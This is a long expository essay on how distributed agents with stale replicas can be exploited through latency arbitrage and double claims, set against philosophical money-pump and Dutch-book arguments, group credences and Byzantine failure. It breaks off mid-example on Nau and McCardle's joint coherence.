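# Latency Arbitrage and Double Spending as Ways to Exploit an Inconsistent Distributed Agent

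## Distributed agents, stale state and money pumps

A distributed agent has parts in different places, each of which keeps its own copy of the facts and can act before it hears from the others. A bank with many branches is a distributed agent, as is a trading firm with desks in New York and Tokyo, and a mind running on computers far apart would be one too. News takes time to travel between the parts, so after any change, some parts keep acting for a while on facts that others already know are wrong.

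An outsider can make money from this in at least two ways. In latency arbitrage, a trader acts on news before a counterparty has updated its prices. In double spending, someone uses the same funds twice by presenting them to parts of a record that have not yet exchanged updates. Both have happened many times on stock exchanges and payment ledgers. Philosophers have studied a similar-looking loss called the money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it with a sure loss. They usually attribute it to a fault in the agent's preferences. A distributed agent with ordinary preferences might suffer a similar loss only because some of its parts have not yet received the latest updates.

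### Replicas, delay and stale state

Engineers call each copy of a record a replica. They keep several because a nearby copy can be read faster than a distant one and because the record then survives the failure of any single machine. When the record changes, a distant replica holds stale state until the update reaches it. The staleness window is the time between the change and the moment a given part of the system can act on it.

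Physics sets a floor under that window. No signal outruns light, so a part at distance *d* from the change cannot learn of it sooner than

*t* = *d* / *c*

where *c* is the speed of light. Angel (2014), in *When Finance Meets Physics*, puts *c* in handy units, about 300 km per millisecond, which gives just under 4 milliseconds for the 730 miles between the futures market in Chicago and the stock markets around New York. For longer routes, *Transmission of market orders through communication line with relativistic delay* (2020) gives 18.7 milliseconds from New York to London and 36.2 from New York to Tokyo. A part that has to ask a question and wait for the reply needs at least twice as long. Real links are slower again, since cables and switches add delays of their own.

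Whether a few milliseconds matter depends on how fast the parts act. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport made this the test of whether a system is distributed at all. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, counts a system as distributed if the delay of a message is not negligible compared with the time between events in a single process. By that test even one computer can qualify, while a firm whose branches write weekly and decide yearly hardly does. (The same ratio matters for imagined brains the size of planets, as Sandberg's *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* points out.)

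Lamport also precisely defined "at the same time". One event happened before another only if a chain of local steps and messages leads from the first to the second. If no such chain connects them in either direction, the events are concurrent, and neither can have influenced the other. Lamport compared this to special relativity, where the order of events depends on which messages could have been sent, rather than which were. If someone withdraws money in New York and someone else withdraws it in London 10 milliseconds later, the two withdrawals are concurrent whatever equipment the bank buys, because no signal can travel between the cities that quickly.

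This vocabulary also applies outside banking and databases. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses it to describe teams of AI models. Each model works from its own context and has no automatic access to the state of the whole team, so it may act on stale information.

System designers choose how much disagreement between replicas to put up with, and two guarantees mark out most of the range.

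Linearizability is the strict condition, under which the replicas together behave like a single copy. Herlihy and Wing (1990), in *Linearizability*, require every operation to appear to take effect at one instant between its start and its finish, so an operation that finishes before another starts must also come before it in the apparent order. They reject, for example, a history in which one process adds an item to a queue once and two processes each remove it.

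Eventual consistency is far weaker. *Eventually Consistent* (Vogels, 2009) defines it as a guarantee that if an object gets no new updates, all readers will eventually get its last updated value. The definition does not limit what they may get before then.

Weak guarantees are still popular. Vogels, writing as Amazon's chief technology officer, describes a shopping cart that accepts new items even when one half of the storage system cannot reach the other, and merges the two versions of the cart afterwards. Waiting would lose sales, and a merged cart does little harm.

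Vogels also gives a rule for when a reader can rely on getting the latest value. Let *N* be the number of replicas, *W* the number that must confirm an update before it counts as complete, and *R* the number a reader consults. If *W* + *R* > *N*, every reader consults at least one replica that has the update. If an agent has two offices that each write to and read from only their own copy, then *N* = 2 and *W* = *R* = 1, so *W* + *R* only equals *N* and the condition fails. To meet it, either the writer or the reader must contact the other office every time, which takes at least 2*d*/*c*.

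### Money pumps and Dutch books

The classical money pump works on a single agent and requires no delay. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a new professor and a corrupt dean. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the extra prestige outweighs a small cut in pay. But the professor also prefers C to A, because the $1,000 difference in pay outweighs the difference in prestige, so the preferences are cyclic.

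The professor starts with contract A. The dean offers to swap it for C for a $20 bribe, and the professor pays because he prefers C. The dean then swaps C for B for another $20, and B for A for another $20. The professor now holds the original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the trades.

A professor who knows the whole sequence in advance can limit the loss by working backwards from the end. The third swap would leave them with A minus the bribes, which they like less than C, so they stop at C after the first swap, having paid one bribe for a contract they do prefer. *Money-Pump Arguments* accepts that this blocks the simple version and then rearranges the offers. Suppose the exploiter first offers to let the agent keep A for a small payment. If the agent refuses, the exploiter will offer B in exchange for A, and if the agent refuses that too, C in exchange for A. The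 agent would accept C at the last stage, so the middle stage is really a choice between B and C, and the agent would take B. The opening offer is therefore a choice between B and A minus the payment. If the payment is small enough, the agent prefers the latter, so even with perfect foresight it pays to keep A, which it could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the bettor, that together lose money whatever happens. It is the betting equivalent of a money pump, which uses swaps. Talbott (2008), in a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, works through the simplest case, in which a person has a degree of belief of 0.51 in a statement and also 0.51 in its denial. If those numbers fix the prices the person will pay, a bookmaker can sell them one ticket worth $1 if the statement is true and another worth $1 if it is false,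 at 51 cents each. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the person spends $1.02 to get back $1.

The general result is a theorem about betting quotients, where a quotient is the price of a bet divided by the total stake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, any quotients that break the axioms of probability allow some set of bets that guarantees one side a net loss. Conversely, quotients that obey the axioms allow no such set, at least under restrictions on the form and number of the bets. Even an agent with absurd beliefs loses money this way only if someone offers the bets and the agent accepts them.

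Armendt (1993) argues in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* that a possible loss matters even if it never happens, because it illustrates a flaw the agent already has. The agent gives two different evaluations to the same thing at the same time and lets both guide its choices, which Armendt calls "divided-mind inconsistency". Someone can exploit this by selling the agent the thing at the higher of its two prices, buying it back at the lower, and keeping the difference.

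Both literatures bar the exploiter from using information that the agent lacks. Armendt's bettor, for example, knows the odds the agent has announced but knows nothing about the world that the agent doesn't. *Money-Pump Arguments* justifies this rule on the grounds that being exploited by someone who knows more "need not be a sign of irrationality". It is fairly clear what an agent knows when it is one mind in one place, but not when it has several parts.

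### Two offices and one purse

Suppose an agent has two offices, East and West, that share one purse. Both offices trade the same good, want more money in the purse, and would agree on every price if they had the same news.

The price of a good rises from 100 to 110. East has received the new price and bids 109, but West has not and still sells at the stale price of 100. An outsider buys a unit from West for 100 and sells it to East for 109, making a profit of 9. The agent ends up with the same stock as before and 9 less money.

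Neither office has done anything foolish by its own lights, as their accounts show:

| | By the office's own price | By the new price |
|---|---|---|
| West sells at 100 | 0 | −10 |
| East buys at 109 | +1 | +1 |
| Whole agent | +1 | −9 |

If the outsider can repeat the trade for *q* units before West catches up, the agent loses 9*q*, or more generally *q* times the gap between the informed office's bid and the stale office's asking price. Such opportunities are common in finance. *Communication Strategies for Low-Latency Trading* (2015) describes a latency arbitrage opportunity as arising whenever the price of one instrument briefly differs between two places, such as Chicago and New York. The example is unusual because one agent quotes both prices. The outsider follows Armendt's recipe of buying from the agent at its low price and selling back at its high one, except that the two evaluations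 are made at different offices.

**The double claim.** The purse holds 100, and each office may pay out all of it to anyone with a valid claim. The outsider has one claim for 100 and sends an accomplice with a copy to each office. East's and West's records both still show 100, so both offices pay. The agent has now paid 200 from a purse of 100, unintentionally extending 100 in credit. With *n* offices and a purse of *P*, the payout can reach *nP*.

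Herlihy and Wing's definition of linearizability rules out this double spending for the same reason that it rules out their example of a queue that is emptied twice. Whichever payment comes first, no money is left for the second. The definition also rules out the stale quote. If East posts its bid of 109 before West sells at 100, the price must have risen before East's bid and yet not have risen by the time of West's later sale. Eventual consistency allows both histories, provided the copies agree in the end. AI agents can overspend in the same way. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) gives the example of two agents who share a budget of 10 and each validly spend 6.

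The examples differ in what goes wrong, a price in one case and a balance in the other, but they rest on the same four conditions:

- The assets are common. Whatever either office gains or loses falls on a single purse.
- Each office has independent power to commit those assets, without asking the other.
- The offices hold different copies of the state. In the double claim the copies start out equal and differ from the first payment onward.
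- An adversary acts inside the staleness window.

If any one of these conditions is removed, the loss disappears or changes character. With separate purses, the stale quote means only that a badly informed trader loses 10 while a well-informed one makes 1, which is common and isn't evidence about either trader as an agent. If West had to clear each sale with East, the outsider would get a refusal or a new price, but every honest customer would have to wait too. If the news reaches West before an adversary does, West reprices and nobody learns that it was exposed.

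The fourth condition is harder to meet for the stale quote than for the double claim, because the outsider cannot outrun light either. If East sends word straight to West at the speed of light and West reprices the instant it arrives, nobody who learned of the rise at East can get to West first. To be sure of a profit, the outsider needs a faster line than the agent's own, a pause at West while it processes the message, or a source of news that reaches West directly while West waits to hear from East. The double claim involves no race. The accomplices can agree on the hour a week ahead, and as long as they present their claims less than *d*/*c* apart, no improvement to the line between the offices will let one office warn the other in time.

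The double claim doesn't depend on news either. The accomplices need to know only that there are two offices and that each will pay, and the agent knows both facts about itself. That comes close to the fair play that the classical arguments require. The stale quote is more doubtful because the outsider knows something West does not, so one could say that West lost to a better-informed trader. But East knew it too, and East and West are supposed to be one agent. Philosophers have debated similar cases involving married couples and groups instead of offices.

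Neither example involves circular preferences. East and West rank outcomes identically, and a single office with the same preferences and up-to-date records would have lost nothing. A very large mind would satisfy the third condition while its surroundings kept changing, since no engineering can remove the delay *d*/*c*, and it would satisfy the second whenever it let its distant parts act without waiting. The question is whether an adversary could drain such a mind of resources in this way, and whether its exploitability would then depend on consistency between its parts rather than on the structure of its preferences.

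## Thought experiments about bettors who share a purse

The philosophical counterpart of the two offices is a married couple with a joint bank account. David Christensen introduced them in *Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs* (1991), and Easwaran and Stern's *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence* quotes the passage in full. The husband's credence (his degree of belief) that it will rain today is 25 percent, and his wife's is 50 percent. A bookmaker offers the husband a bet in which he pays $3 if it rains and receives $1 if it stays dry. The bookmaker then offers the wife a bet in which she receives $2 if it rains and pays $2 if it stays dry. Each bet is fair by the taker's own credence, so both accept.

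| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Husband's bet | −3 | +1 |
| Wife's bet | +2 | −2 |
| Joint account | −1 | −1 |

The couple disagree about the chance of rain, so they lose $1 whether or not it rains. Unlike the two offices, they faced no communication delay and could have talked before betting.

Christensen's real target was an argument about individuals. Philosophers had used Dutch books spread over time, or Dutch strategies, to defend a rule called conditionalization, which says that when you learn something, you should adopt the credences you already held supposing it was true. Easwaran and Stern illustrate this with a Mars rover. Someone is 40 percent confident that it will launch and 30 percent confident that it will land, which commits them to 75 percent (0.30 / 0.40) confidence that it will land if it launches. So they take a bet that gains $25 if the rover launches and lands, loses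 $75 if it launches and doesn't land, and lapses if it never launches. The rover launches, but their confidence in a landing moves to 50 percent. The bookmaker now pays them $50 for a promise of $100 if it lands. They lose $25 whether or not it lands, and a small side bet on the launch ensures that they also lose money if the rover never launches.

This becomes a Dutch book against two people at once if the later bet goes to someone else, who already thinks a rover that launches has only a 50 percent chance of landing. The sums stay the same. Miller (2022), in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures*, describes the general method as replacing the bettor's future self with a second person who exists alongside the first. Miller also credits Ryder (1981), in *Consequences of a Simple Extension of the Dutch Book Argument*, with an earlier formal treatment of disagreement as inconsistency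 within a group.

Christensen used the conversion to discredit the argument about one person. Nobody thinks a husband must share his wife's opinion of the weather just because they have a joint account, so the couple's loss doesn't show that either of them is irrational. The Dutch strategy against one person has the same structure, so it can't show that it is irrational to think one thing now and another later. Christensen still accepted arguments from ordinary Dutch books, which exploit a single set of credences at a single time.

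The philosopher Darrell Rowbottom, whom Easwaran and Stern quote, finds this too lenient. He thinks a couple who kept placing opposed bets, when a short conversation would stop the losses, would surely be irrational. Easwaran and Stern mostly agree with him but attach two conditions. The members of a group are under pressure to agree when they share some value and can coordinate. If one spouse buys strawberries for a picnic while the other buys a roast for a rainy evening, they have made a mistake, because they were shopping for one dinner and could have asked each other. But Easwaran and Stern find "no irrationality here, but rather just tragedy" when two mathematicians, one in Berkeley and one in Leningrad in 1965, each hold half the solution to a famous problem and cannot write to each other because of the Cold War.

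By that standard the two offices are blameless inside the staleness window, since they share a purse but cannot yet coordinate. It is less clear what they could have arranged beforehand. Easwaran and Stern discuss a person who drinks too much and can't remember the evening. The next morning, the person can't coordinate with the night before, yet the person as a whole could have drunk less. They leave both ways of judging the case open. They suggest that groups who foresee such gaps should organize themselves in advance, and that a group unable to agree perfectly should come as close as it can. One measure of closeness is how much a Dutch book could extract from the group.

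### The Story of the Hats

No difference in evidence explains the spouses' disagreement, so one could say that the bookmaker profits from a mistake by one of them. *Bets on Hats* (Bovens and Rabinowicz, 2011) describes a case designed to rule out this explanation. Its players start from the same probabilities, reason flawlessly, want the same thing and know all this about each other.

Three players each put on a hat in the dark. Each hat is black or white, decided by a separate flip of a fair coin. When the lights go on, each player will see the other two hats but not their own. The players share their assets, and any of them can commit those assets without asking the others. Let *A* be the statement that the hats are not all the same color. *A* is true in six of the eight equally likely combinations, so in the dark every player gives it a probability of 3/4.

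What happens when the lights go on depends on the hats:

- If *A* is true, two hats match and one is odd. The player in the odd hat sees a matching pair and can't tell whether their own hat completes the set, so their probability for *A* is 1/2. The other two each see one black and one white hat and know that *A* is true.
- If *A* is false, all three players see a matching pair, and all three are at 1/2.

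At least one player is therefore sure to give *A* a probability of 1/2, and the bookmaker knows this without seeing any hats. While the lights are off, the bookmaker sells the group a bet that pays $4 if *A* is true. The price is $3, which is fair at a probability of 3/4. After the lights go on, the bookmaker offers to buy a single $4 bet on *A* for $2. That price is fair at a probability of 1/2, so someone should be willing to sell.

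| | *A* true | *A* false |
|---|---|---|
| Group buys the first bet | −3 + 4 | −3 |
| Group sells the second bet | +2 − 4 | +2 |
| Group's total | −1 | −1 |

Bovens and Rabinowicz also give a version in which no time passes, which is the closest match to an agent whose parts are separated in space. Alice, Barbara and Carol wear the hats and can see each other's. A fourth member, Diana, has no hat and can't see anyone. Diana still gives the bet a 3/4 chance of winning, while at least one of the others gives it 1/2. The bookmaker sells Diana the bet for $3 and, at the same time, offers to buy one back from any of the other three for $2. Diana is like a distant office that the news has not reached, though none of Diana's beliefs are false.

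If this worked, it would be a serious result, because a group would lose money even though all its members were trying to enlarge the common purse. A prisoner's dilemma also leaves a group worse off than it could have been, but its players each act in their own interest.

It doesn't work, as Bovens and Rabinowicz go on to show. The mistake is in the step from "Alice's probability is 1/2" to "Alice should offer to sell at 1/2". Suppose the group plans for everyone who sees a matching pair to volunteer, and the bookmaker picks one volunteer at random. Alice sees a matching pair and asks when her offer would make a difference. If the hats differ, she is the only volunteer, and the group sells a bet it will lose. If the hats all match, Barbara and Carol will volunteer too, and the group makes its $2 whether or not she offers.

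| | Hats differ | Hats all match | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice volunteers | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| Alice holds back | 0 | +2 | +1 |

Alice can improve the group's result by holding back, so the plan is not a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies that no player can improve on by changing only their own).

This can't be the whole answer, because Barbara and Carol can reason in the same way. If all three hold back, nobody collects the $2 when the hats match, and Alice was relying on the others to collect it. Bovens and Rabinowicz therefore look for strategies that work when everyone reasons alike. One candidate is for everybody to volunteer no matter what they see. This is a Nash equilibrium, since no single player's choice changes anything when the other two volunteer anyway, but it would give the bookmaker the profit.

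They reject it using a stricter test from the economist Reinhard Selten. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if each strategy in it remains a best choice when the other players have some small chance of doing something else by mistake. Suppose a player sees one black and one white hat, and so knows that selling will cost the group $2. Volunteering gains nothing, and it causes the loss if the other two both mistakenly fail to volunteer. So no one should volunteer on seeing different hats, and the always-volunteer equilibrium fails the test. No trembling-hand perfect equilibrium has every player volunteer for certain on seeing a matching pair, so the bookmaker can't be sure of finding a seller.

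In the most natural equilibrium that passes, everybody holds back. The group then has only its first bet, which gains $1 with probability 3/4 and loses $3 with probability 1/4. The expected gain is zero, so the bookmaker has a fair gamble instead of the intended sure profit.

The same point holds before the lights go on. Some player always sees a matching pair, so if the group's policy is to sell whenever a player sees one, it will always sell. The group would be committing to sell for $2 a ticket that every member values at $3.

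An earlier paper, *A Dutch Book for Group Decision-Making?* (Bovens and Rabinowicz, 2009), shows that players who care only about their own winnings should also hold back. If everyone volunteers on seeing a matching pair, a player is certain to get the bet when it loses but has only a one-in-three chance when it wins. The average result is a loss of 2/3 of a dollar, even though the bet looked fair. Being willing to bet at some odds is therefore different from posting those odds for anyone to take.

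In this example, a player with a credence of 1/2 loses nothing by holding back, because the second bet is worth exactly zero to them. The 2009 paper also considers a bookmaker who makes the bet more attractive by slightly cutting the $4 payout. The players then volunteer some of the time. If the cut is 50 cents and they are playing for the group, then in the symmetric equilibrium each volunteers about 13 percent of the time on seeing a matching pair, and the group gains about 2 cents on average from the second bet. The group will sometimes complete the losing pair of trades, but the bookmaker can't force it to.

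### Group-Reflection

Bovens and Rabinowicz trace the apparent trap to a principle that the players violate. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen had argued that people should trust their future selves, a rule called Reflection: supposing that your later probability for something will be *k* or less, your present probability for it should be *k* or less as well. Group-Reflection extends this trust to every member of a group. Let *E* be the statement that some member will give *X* a probability of *k* or less. If a member thinks *E* possible, then that member's own probabilities should satisfy

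*P*(*X* | *E*) ≤ *k*

In the dark, each hat player gives *A* a probability of 3/4, even though each is certain that someone will soon give it a probability of 1/2. This breaks the rule, but the players are right to break it.

There is a general recipe for exploiting a group that breaks it. Suppose some member's *P*(*X* | *E*) is at least *y*, which is greater than *k*, and that their *P*(*E*) is at least *z*, which is greater than zero. The bookmaker makes three trades, the first two of them at the outset:

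1. Sell a bet on *X* with stake *S* at a price of *Sy*, to lapse if *E* turns out false.
2. Sell a side bet on *E* with stake *S*(*y* − *k*) at a price of *zS*(*y* − *k*).
3. Later, offer to buy a bet on *X* with stake *S* from any member for *Sk*.

If *E* is false, the main bet lapses, nobody sells at the third step, and the bookmaker keeps the price of the side bet. If *E* is true, the bookmaker makes *S*(*y* − *k*) on the two bets on *X*, pays out the same amount on the side bet, and still keeps the side bet's price. The profit is *zS*(*y* − *k*) either way. A bookmaker can use the same method to exploit a couple who may not actually disagree. It is enough that the husband suspects his wife of being too pessimistic and would discount her view.

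The Dutch book is most likely to fail at the third trade, because several members may be able to accept it and each may have reason to leave it to the others. If only one member could accept, nobody else's choice matters, and Bovens and Rabinowicz call the Dutch book "unassailable". This is the case for the married couple, because only the wife would take the second bet.

That situation can't arise, though, if the players start with the same probabilities and update them correctly. Suppose only Alice could ever sell the second bet. Her probability for *A* starts at 3/4, so its possible values after the lights go on must average 3/4, and nobody could know in advance that it would be 1/2. The hats guarantee a seller only because there are three possible sellers. A bookmaker with no inside information therefore needs either several possible sellers, who have reason to hold back, or members who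 disagree for some reason other than evidence.

Bovens and Rabinowicz repair Group-Reflection by restricting whom a member must trust. The trusted member must start from the same probabilities, reason well, and have all the evidence that anyone else in the group has. None of the hat players qualifies, since none can see their own hat. In the two-office example, East qualifies when it has heard everything West has heard and also the new price. West would adopt East's price if it knew that price. West therefore obeys the restricted rule but still sells a good worth 110 for 100.

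### What the bookmaker may know

Whether the outsider's trade with West counts as a Dutch book depends on the rule that the bookmaker may know no more than the bettor. Alan Hájek's survey of Dutch book arguments explains that without this rule, a bookmaker who knows all the results could take anyone's money, even though the same bets would have paid the bettor had the results been different. Because the bettor would not lose under every outcome, the loss shows nothing about the bettor's beliefs.

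The bookmaker has to know the bettor's own credences, but Mahtani shows in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* that this knowledge must be limited. A bettor might think in the morning that rain is 1/2 likely to cancel the cricket, then raise that to 3/4 by lunchtime because dark clouds have gathered. A bookmaker who knew in advance that this would happen could buy a ticket worth £1 if the match is cancelled from the bettor for 50 pence in the morning, and sell it back for 75 pence at lunch. The bettor would lose 25 pence whether or not the match was cancelled, despite having responded sensibly to the evidence. Mahtani concludes that the bookmaker may know only the bettor's current credences, not future ones.

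The two prices can also occur in two places instead of at two times. The East office has seen the clouds and has a credence of 3/4, while the West office has not heard and is still at 1/2. An outsider buys the ticket from West for 50 pence and sells it to East for 75. Mahtani's limit protects the person at the cricket, whose lunchtime price was hidden in the morning, but not the two offices, because the outsider can already see the agent's "later" price at East.

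This outsider has seen both quotes and so knows more than either of the agent's offices. West doesn't know about the clouds. East does, but may not know whether West has heard. If the offices pooled everything they know, however, they would know everything the outsider does. Logicians call what a group would know by pooling its information distributed knowledge.

The rule excuses the loss if the outsider is compared with each office separately, because the outsider is better informed than each one, but the outsider has no advantage over the pool, and by that comparison the trade is a Dutch book against the whole agent. Bovens and Rabinowicz apply a much stricter standard than either of these, under which the bookmaker knows only what is common knowledge among the players, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

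The purpose of the rule favors comparing the outsider with each office. According to Hájek, a Dutch book is meant to reveal an irrationality that is internal to the bettor's beliefs and that reasoning alone could, in principle, discover. West cannot learn by reasoning that there are clouds over East. Someone has to send a message, which takes time. Still, this outsider differs from a bookmaker who merely knows the results, because once both trades are complete, the outsider keeps the 25 pence whether or not anyone plays cricket. The trade therefore has the form of a Dutch book, even though the explanation for it is that West did not know about the clouds.

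Mahtani imagines the bookmaker reading the bettor's credences off a spreadsheet with one row for each statement. If East and West each have a spreadsheet, both spreadsheets are coherent. If they share one, it gives the same statement two different values and is incoherent. Rowbottom's own account of group belief, in *Group level interpretations of probability* (2013), supports treating the two offices separately. He takes a group's degree of belief to be a betting quotient that its members have agreed on, which can rest on all their information combined. Until the two offices have exchanged messages, they have agreed on nothing, so on this view they have no joint belief about the cricket that could be incoherent.

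West has some protection, because an offer is itself evidence. As Bovens and Rabinowicz point out, someone who is offered a bet may suspect that the other side has special expertise and become less sure of their own opinion. West can ask why this stranger wants the ticket now, much as Alice asked when her offer would make a difference. Economists call the problem adverse selection, meaning that an offer tends to be accepted just when acceptance hurts the person who made it. Traders who quote prices on exchanges guard against it by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices. But suspicion has a drawback for West that it didn't have for Alice, since most people who come to an office are ordinary customers.

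### Delay and Byzantine failure

Miller argues that all these losses, including the ordinary Dutch books that Christensen accepted, come from one kind of malfunction, which computer scientists call a Byzantine failure. The name comes from a problem that Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease posed in 1982. Several generals are besieging a city and must all attack or all retreat, but some may be traitors who send conflicting messages to different colleagues. With *t* traitors, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if there are at least 3*t* + 1 generals in all. If nobody can forge a message without being caught, a simple majority of loyal generals is enough.

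A broken processor that sends different values to different neighbors does the same damage as a treacherous one. A Byzantine fault is a defect that shows different symptoms to different observers. A Byzantine failure occurs when the fault goes uncorrected and a system loses the agreement it needs.

In Miller's clearest example, which Christensen discussed elsewhere, two friends add up the same restaurant bill and get different totals. At least one of them has skipped a line or forgotten to carry a digit without noticing. They have no third person they both trust, and two people are too few for a majority vote, so they can't tell whose total to use. Miller interprets the married couple the same way, except that the mistake is undue pessimism rather than bad arithmetic. A single person can also add up the bill twice and get two answers, which corresponds to a Dutch strategy. Even an ordinary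 Dutch book against one person at one time can result from an unchecked mistake in arithmetic.

This is the basis of Miller's reply to Christensen, who treated only the ordinary Dutch book as a sign of irrationality. If the same fault can produce all three kinds of loss, and anyone with such a fault is open to all three, there is no principled reason to treat one kind as a sign of irrationality and excuse the others. Miller accepts that this makes ideal rationality a standard no human meets. In practice, the argument recommends only that partners who share an account and suspect they disagree avoid visiting a bookmaker together.

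An honest delay like the one behind West's stale price can meet much of Miller's adopted definition of a Byzantine fault, on which a fault corrupts a process permanently and undetectably, so that it acts in an arbitrary way. Miller sets aside questions of timing and uses "permanently" to mean only that the fault lasts to the end of the turn. A delay of milliseconds can therefore qualify as permanent if the outsider finishes trading inside the staleness window, because West's price is then stale for the whole turn. West also can't detect the problem by itself until a message arrives.

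The delay does not meet the last part of the definition. Miller uses "arbitrary" to mean that someone who knew the algorithm still could not predict the result. West's price is completely predictable because it is the correct price from before the news. West has also made no arithmetic errors and has told everyone the same thing.

Miller also says that agents free of Byzantine failures can differ only because they have different evidence, and that no two-person Dutch book is then possible against them. East and West have no faults and differ only in their evidence, yet they lose money. They are not a counterexample, because Miller's definition of a Dutch book includes the rule about the bookmaker's knowledge, and the outsider has evidence that West lacks. The claim therefore doesn't rule out losses to someone who has seen both prices. It also depends on the players being as careful as Alice.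 Hat players with no Byzantine faults would still lose $1 every time if they simply posted their credences as prices.

The remedies differ as well. Miller notes that extra redundancy would prevent both Dutch strategies and Dutch books against two people, because with enough people adding up the bill, the group can outvote whoever got it wrong. Extra copies of West's record would not help. Four offices waiting for the same news from East would all vote for the old price. Signing the messages wouldn't help either, since a signature proves who sent a price but not that the price is still current.

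## Preferences and consistency as separate sources of exploitability

The professor in the money pump had circular preferences but up-to-date information, while West had ordinary preferences but an out-of-date price. We can test whether either defect alone is enough to cause a sure loss by giving a single agent each one separately, then both, then neither.

### Four cases

The agent again has offices in East and West and a shared purse. It holds contract A from the professor's example, and it also trades the good whose price has just risen from 100 to 110. An office that knows about the rise buys at 109 and sells at 110, while one that doesn't know buys at 99 and sells at 100.

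An outsider tries two schemes. In the contract scheme, the outsider makes the same offers that worked on the professor despite the professor's foresight. The outsider first offers to let the agent keep A for $20, then to swap A for B, then to swap A for C, and stops as soon as the agent accepts an offer. In the price scheme, the outsider buys a unit of the good from one office and sells it to the other.

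Suppose the agent prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, and both offices know the new price. The agent would turn down B and C, so it can refuse to pay and still keep A. The price scheme would cost the outsider 1, since both offices sell at 110 and buy at 109. If West does not know the new price, the contract scheme still fails, but the outsider can buy from West at 100 and sell to the other office at 109.

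If the agent has the professor's preferences, so that it prefers C to A, it pays the $20 at once, as the professor does, even when both offices have all the news. If West's news is also out of date, both schemes work.

| Agent's loss | Both offices up to date | West stale |
|---|---|---|
| Transitive preferences | 0 | 9 |
| Cyclic preferences | 20 | 29 |

The top left cell is zero for any such scheme. Suppose the agent puts a money value *V* on every stock of goods it could hold and accepts a trade only if *V* plus its cash does not fall. A series of trades that restores the original goods but leaves less cash would lower that total, so at least one trade in the series must lower it, and the agent would refuse that trade.

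Each defect breaks this argument at a different point. A cyclic agent has no *V*, because it would need *V*(A) > *V*(B) > *V*(C) > *V*(A). East and West each have a valid *V*, but East values the unit at 110 and West values it at 100. Each office's trade is acceptable by its own figures, but no single set of figures makes both trades acceptable.

### Foresight

Philosophers have long disputed the argument behind the cyclic row of the table. *Money-Pump Arguments* traces the first example to a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, who credited it to Norman Dalkey. On one reading, they may have meant to show that the professor will regret not choosing another contract, whichever one he chooses, rather than that he can be exploited.

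The usual defense of cyclic preferences is foresight, which lets the professor stop after the first of the dean's three swaps. Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, shows that it fails against a persistent exploiter, who visits three times regardless and repeats any offer the agent has refused. The agent can work out the result backwards:

- On the last visit, it always swaps, because it always prefers what is on offer to what it has.
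- If it holds C on the second visit, swapping leads to A minus the payments and refusing leads to B. It swaps.
- If it still holds A on the second visit, swapping leads to B and refusing leads to C. It swaps then too.
- On the first visit, it is therefore choosing between A minus the payments and B. It prefers the former, so it makes all three swaps and pays for what it already had.

This reasoning requires the agent to trust itself to choose rationally even after it has made a mistake. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid that assumption with the contract scheme used above, in which the recommended move always ends the dealing. They also extend the scheme to more offers. If a one-cent difference never reverses the agent's preferences, a long enough chain of offers makes the agent pay over a million dollars at its first choice.

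In all these arguments, the agent knows every offer in advance, and its later selves know what its earlier selves chose. West lacks this knowledge. To defend itself by working backwards, West would have to know that the outsider will take the unit to East and get 109 for it. But once West knows that East is bidding 109, it has received the news and will raise its own price, so it no longer needs the foresight. West can know in general that prices move and that some customers hear about it first. This gives it a reason to charge more or sell less, but West can't tell from this which customer to refuse.

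Staleness can also deprive an agent with cyclic preferences of foresight. Suppose the dean offers his three swaps, at $20 each, to three offices that cannot reach one another in time. Each office sees the agent's current contract, but only one knows the dean's schedule. If the first office knows it, that office can predict that the other two will each accept an attractive swap, so it compares A with A minus $60 and refuses. If the last office knows it, the agent pays all $60. The schedule was part of the agent's distributed knowledge, and with synchronized offices the agent would have stopped after one swap. The loss from cyclic preferences and staleness together can therefore be larger than the sum of the losses from each alone.

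### Joint coherence

Comparing values of *V* works for offices that post prices, but parts of an agent may also have to guess what other parts will do. *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games* (Nau and McCardle, 1990) extends the Dutch book test to that situation, using a game in which each player's payoff depends on everyone's choices. An outside observer knows the payoffs and bets against all the players.

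If player *i* chooses strategy *j* when *k* was available, Nau and McCardle treat the choice as accepting a gamble. The player receives what *j* pays and gives up what *k* would have paid:

*u*ᵢ(*j*, *s*₋ᵢ) − *u*ᵢ(*k*, *s*₋ᵢ)

where *s*₋ᵢ stands for what the other players do. The gamble counts only if the player really does choose *j*. Each gamble becomes a column of a matrix *G*, which has one row for every possible outcome of the game. The observer picks a multiplier of zero or more for every column. If *α* is the list of multipliers, then *Gα* gives the players' combined winnings in each outcome. An outcome is jointly incoherent if some choice of *α* makes the players lose in that outcome and never makes them gain in any other. The observer doesn't care which player pays, so the test treats the players as if they had a shared purse.

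One of Nau and McCardle's examples has two players, Row and Column. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Bottom | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |

Row always gets 1 more from Top than from Bottom. Column does better with Right only if Row plays Bottom. The observer puts a multiplier of 2 on Row's gamble of Bottom over Top, a multiplier of 1 on Column's gamble of Right over Left, and zero on everything else.

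| Outcome | Row's winnings | Column's winnings | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top, Left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top, Right | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Bottom, Left | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Bottom, Right | −2 | +1 | −1 |

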